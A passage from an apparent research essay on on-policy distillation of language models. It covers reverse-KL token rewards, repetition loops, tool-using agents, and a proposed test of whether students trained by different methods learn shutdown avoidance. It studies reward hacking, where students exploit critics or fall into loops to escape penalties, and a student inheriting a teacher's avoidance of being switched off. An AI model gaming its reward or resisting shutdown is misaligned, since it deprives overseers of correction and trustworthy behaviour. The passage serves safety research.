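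A student trained with γ = 0 can still learn to avoid tokens that lead to errors later. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were ordinary arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the largest penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost none, because it follows predictably from the text before it. The teacher gives those first tokens low probability, so the student is penalized for them even though rewards from later tokens don't count toward them.

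### When matching the teacher goes wrong

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. This is true of complete responses, but training works with single tokens. Fu and colleagues found that students got stuck repeating the same text. Once a passage has repeated a few times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to further repetition, so the student receives almost no penalty for it.

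Averaging the divergence over tokens can hide the problem. If the student falls into a loop in 10% of its responses and the teacher in 0.1%, that difference alone makes the divergence at least 0.37 per response. In responses of 1,000 tokens, this is only about 0.0004 per token, which an engineer watching the average would hardly notice.

A higher γ could give the student an incentive to enter loops. Suppose the student receives a penalty of 0.05 per token on ordinary text, because it can't copy the teacher exactly, and no penalty inside a loop. Entering the loop brings a one-time penalty of 5, which means choosing a token that the student considers about 150 times as likely as the teacher does. If the text could go on forever, entering the loop would give a smaller total discounted penalty at any γ above 0.99. Ending the response early would also avoid further penalties, which is the termination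 bias of a reward that is negative on average. At γ = 0, neither incentive exists, although a loop that starts by chance still goes uncorrected.

Fu and colleagues also traced some errors to mismatched vocabularies. The student and teacher may split the marker that opens the student's reasoning into different tokens, and the student then gets a penalty even though the text is the same. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 28.2% on five mathematics tests, while the teacher averaged 56.0%. Standard token-level distillation raised the student's average to 36.4%, and ignoring the problematic markers raised it further to 40.7%.

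Their main remedy compares the two models on all the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, instead of only the one the student generated. It reached 41.7%, and ignoring the markers made little difference. But *REVO* (2026) found that comparing only the most probable tokens did no better than the standard method, so this remedy may not work everywhere.

Other work attributes problems to noise in single-token rewards. *KL for a KL* links this noise to unstable training. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* that learning stalls where the student and teacher already agree, and that the student explores too little when the teacher's corrections are weak.

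A student's output can also become less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that a small student failed to reproduce its teacher's uncertainty, and attributed this to reverse KL, which favours settling on one of the teacher's options. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) separated the effect of reverse KL from that of training on the student's own text. It found that reverse KL lowers the variety of the student's output, while training on the student's own text raises it by an amount two to three times smaller.

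### Agents that act through tools

Fu and colleagues also tested token-level distillation on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which each command changes what the model can do next. The student initially succeeded 21.9% of the time, and its teacher, which others had already trained for the task, succeeded 95.3% of the time. Standard token-level distillation raised the student's success rate to 90.6%, and the best variant raised it to 97.7%.

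So the student learned a multi-step task from updates that didn't credit any command for its consequences. DAgger did something similar on simulated robots, and both results have the same explanation. If a capable teacher can judge every situation the student gets into, the student doesn't have to work out for itself where its actions lead. Like a cloned policy, the student also inherits the results of the teacher's planning, so if the teacher avoids being switched off, the student would learn to avoid it too, even with γ = 0.

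Robots often have no such teacher. Wan and colleagues train one from a fixed set of demonstrations while the student practises. The teacher supplies an AIRL-style reward, which the student maximizes over the long run. It also supplies a target action in each state the student visits, but matching that action earns no credit for its effect on later states. They report that the two signals together worked better than either alone. This suggests that credit for later states is still useful when the teacher's target actions are unreliable in states the demonstrations don't cover, as they are when the teacher has learned only from those demonstrations.

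### Testing for shutdown avoidance

Chi, Ma, Cai and their colleagues all measured the quality of their students' answers. None tested whether an adversarially trained student resists shutdown or gathers resources, and their students had no tools to do either. They observed students exploiting only the discriminator or critic, through long answers and recycled tricks.

Comparing released models would be a poor substitute for such a test. A model known for reinforcement learning usually also differs from one known for imitation in size, data, ability and safety training. Most released models have also had some of both kinds of training. In addition, a model that describes escaping shutdown in a written scenario may behave differently when it has real tools.

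A controlled test would train copies of one base model to match one teacher on tasks with tools, including some in which an operator asks the model to stop. The copies would differ only in how training assigns credit: behavioral cloning, token-level distillation, sequence-level distillation, and a discriminator that scores whole sessions. Researchers would also need to measure how often the teacher refuses to stop, because a student that refuses equally often may only be imitating it accurately.
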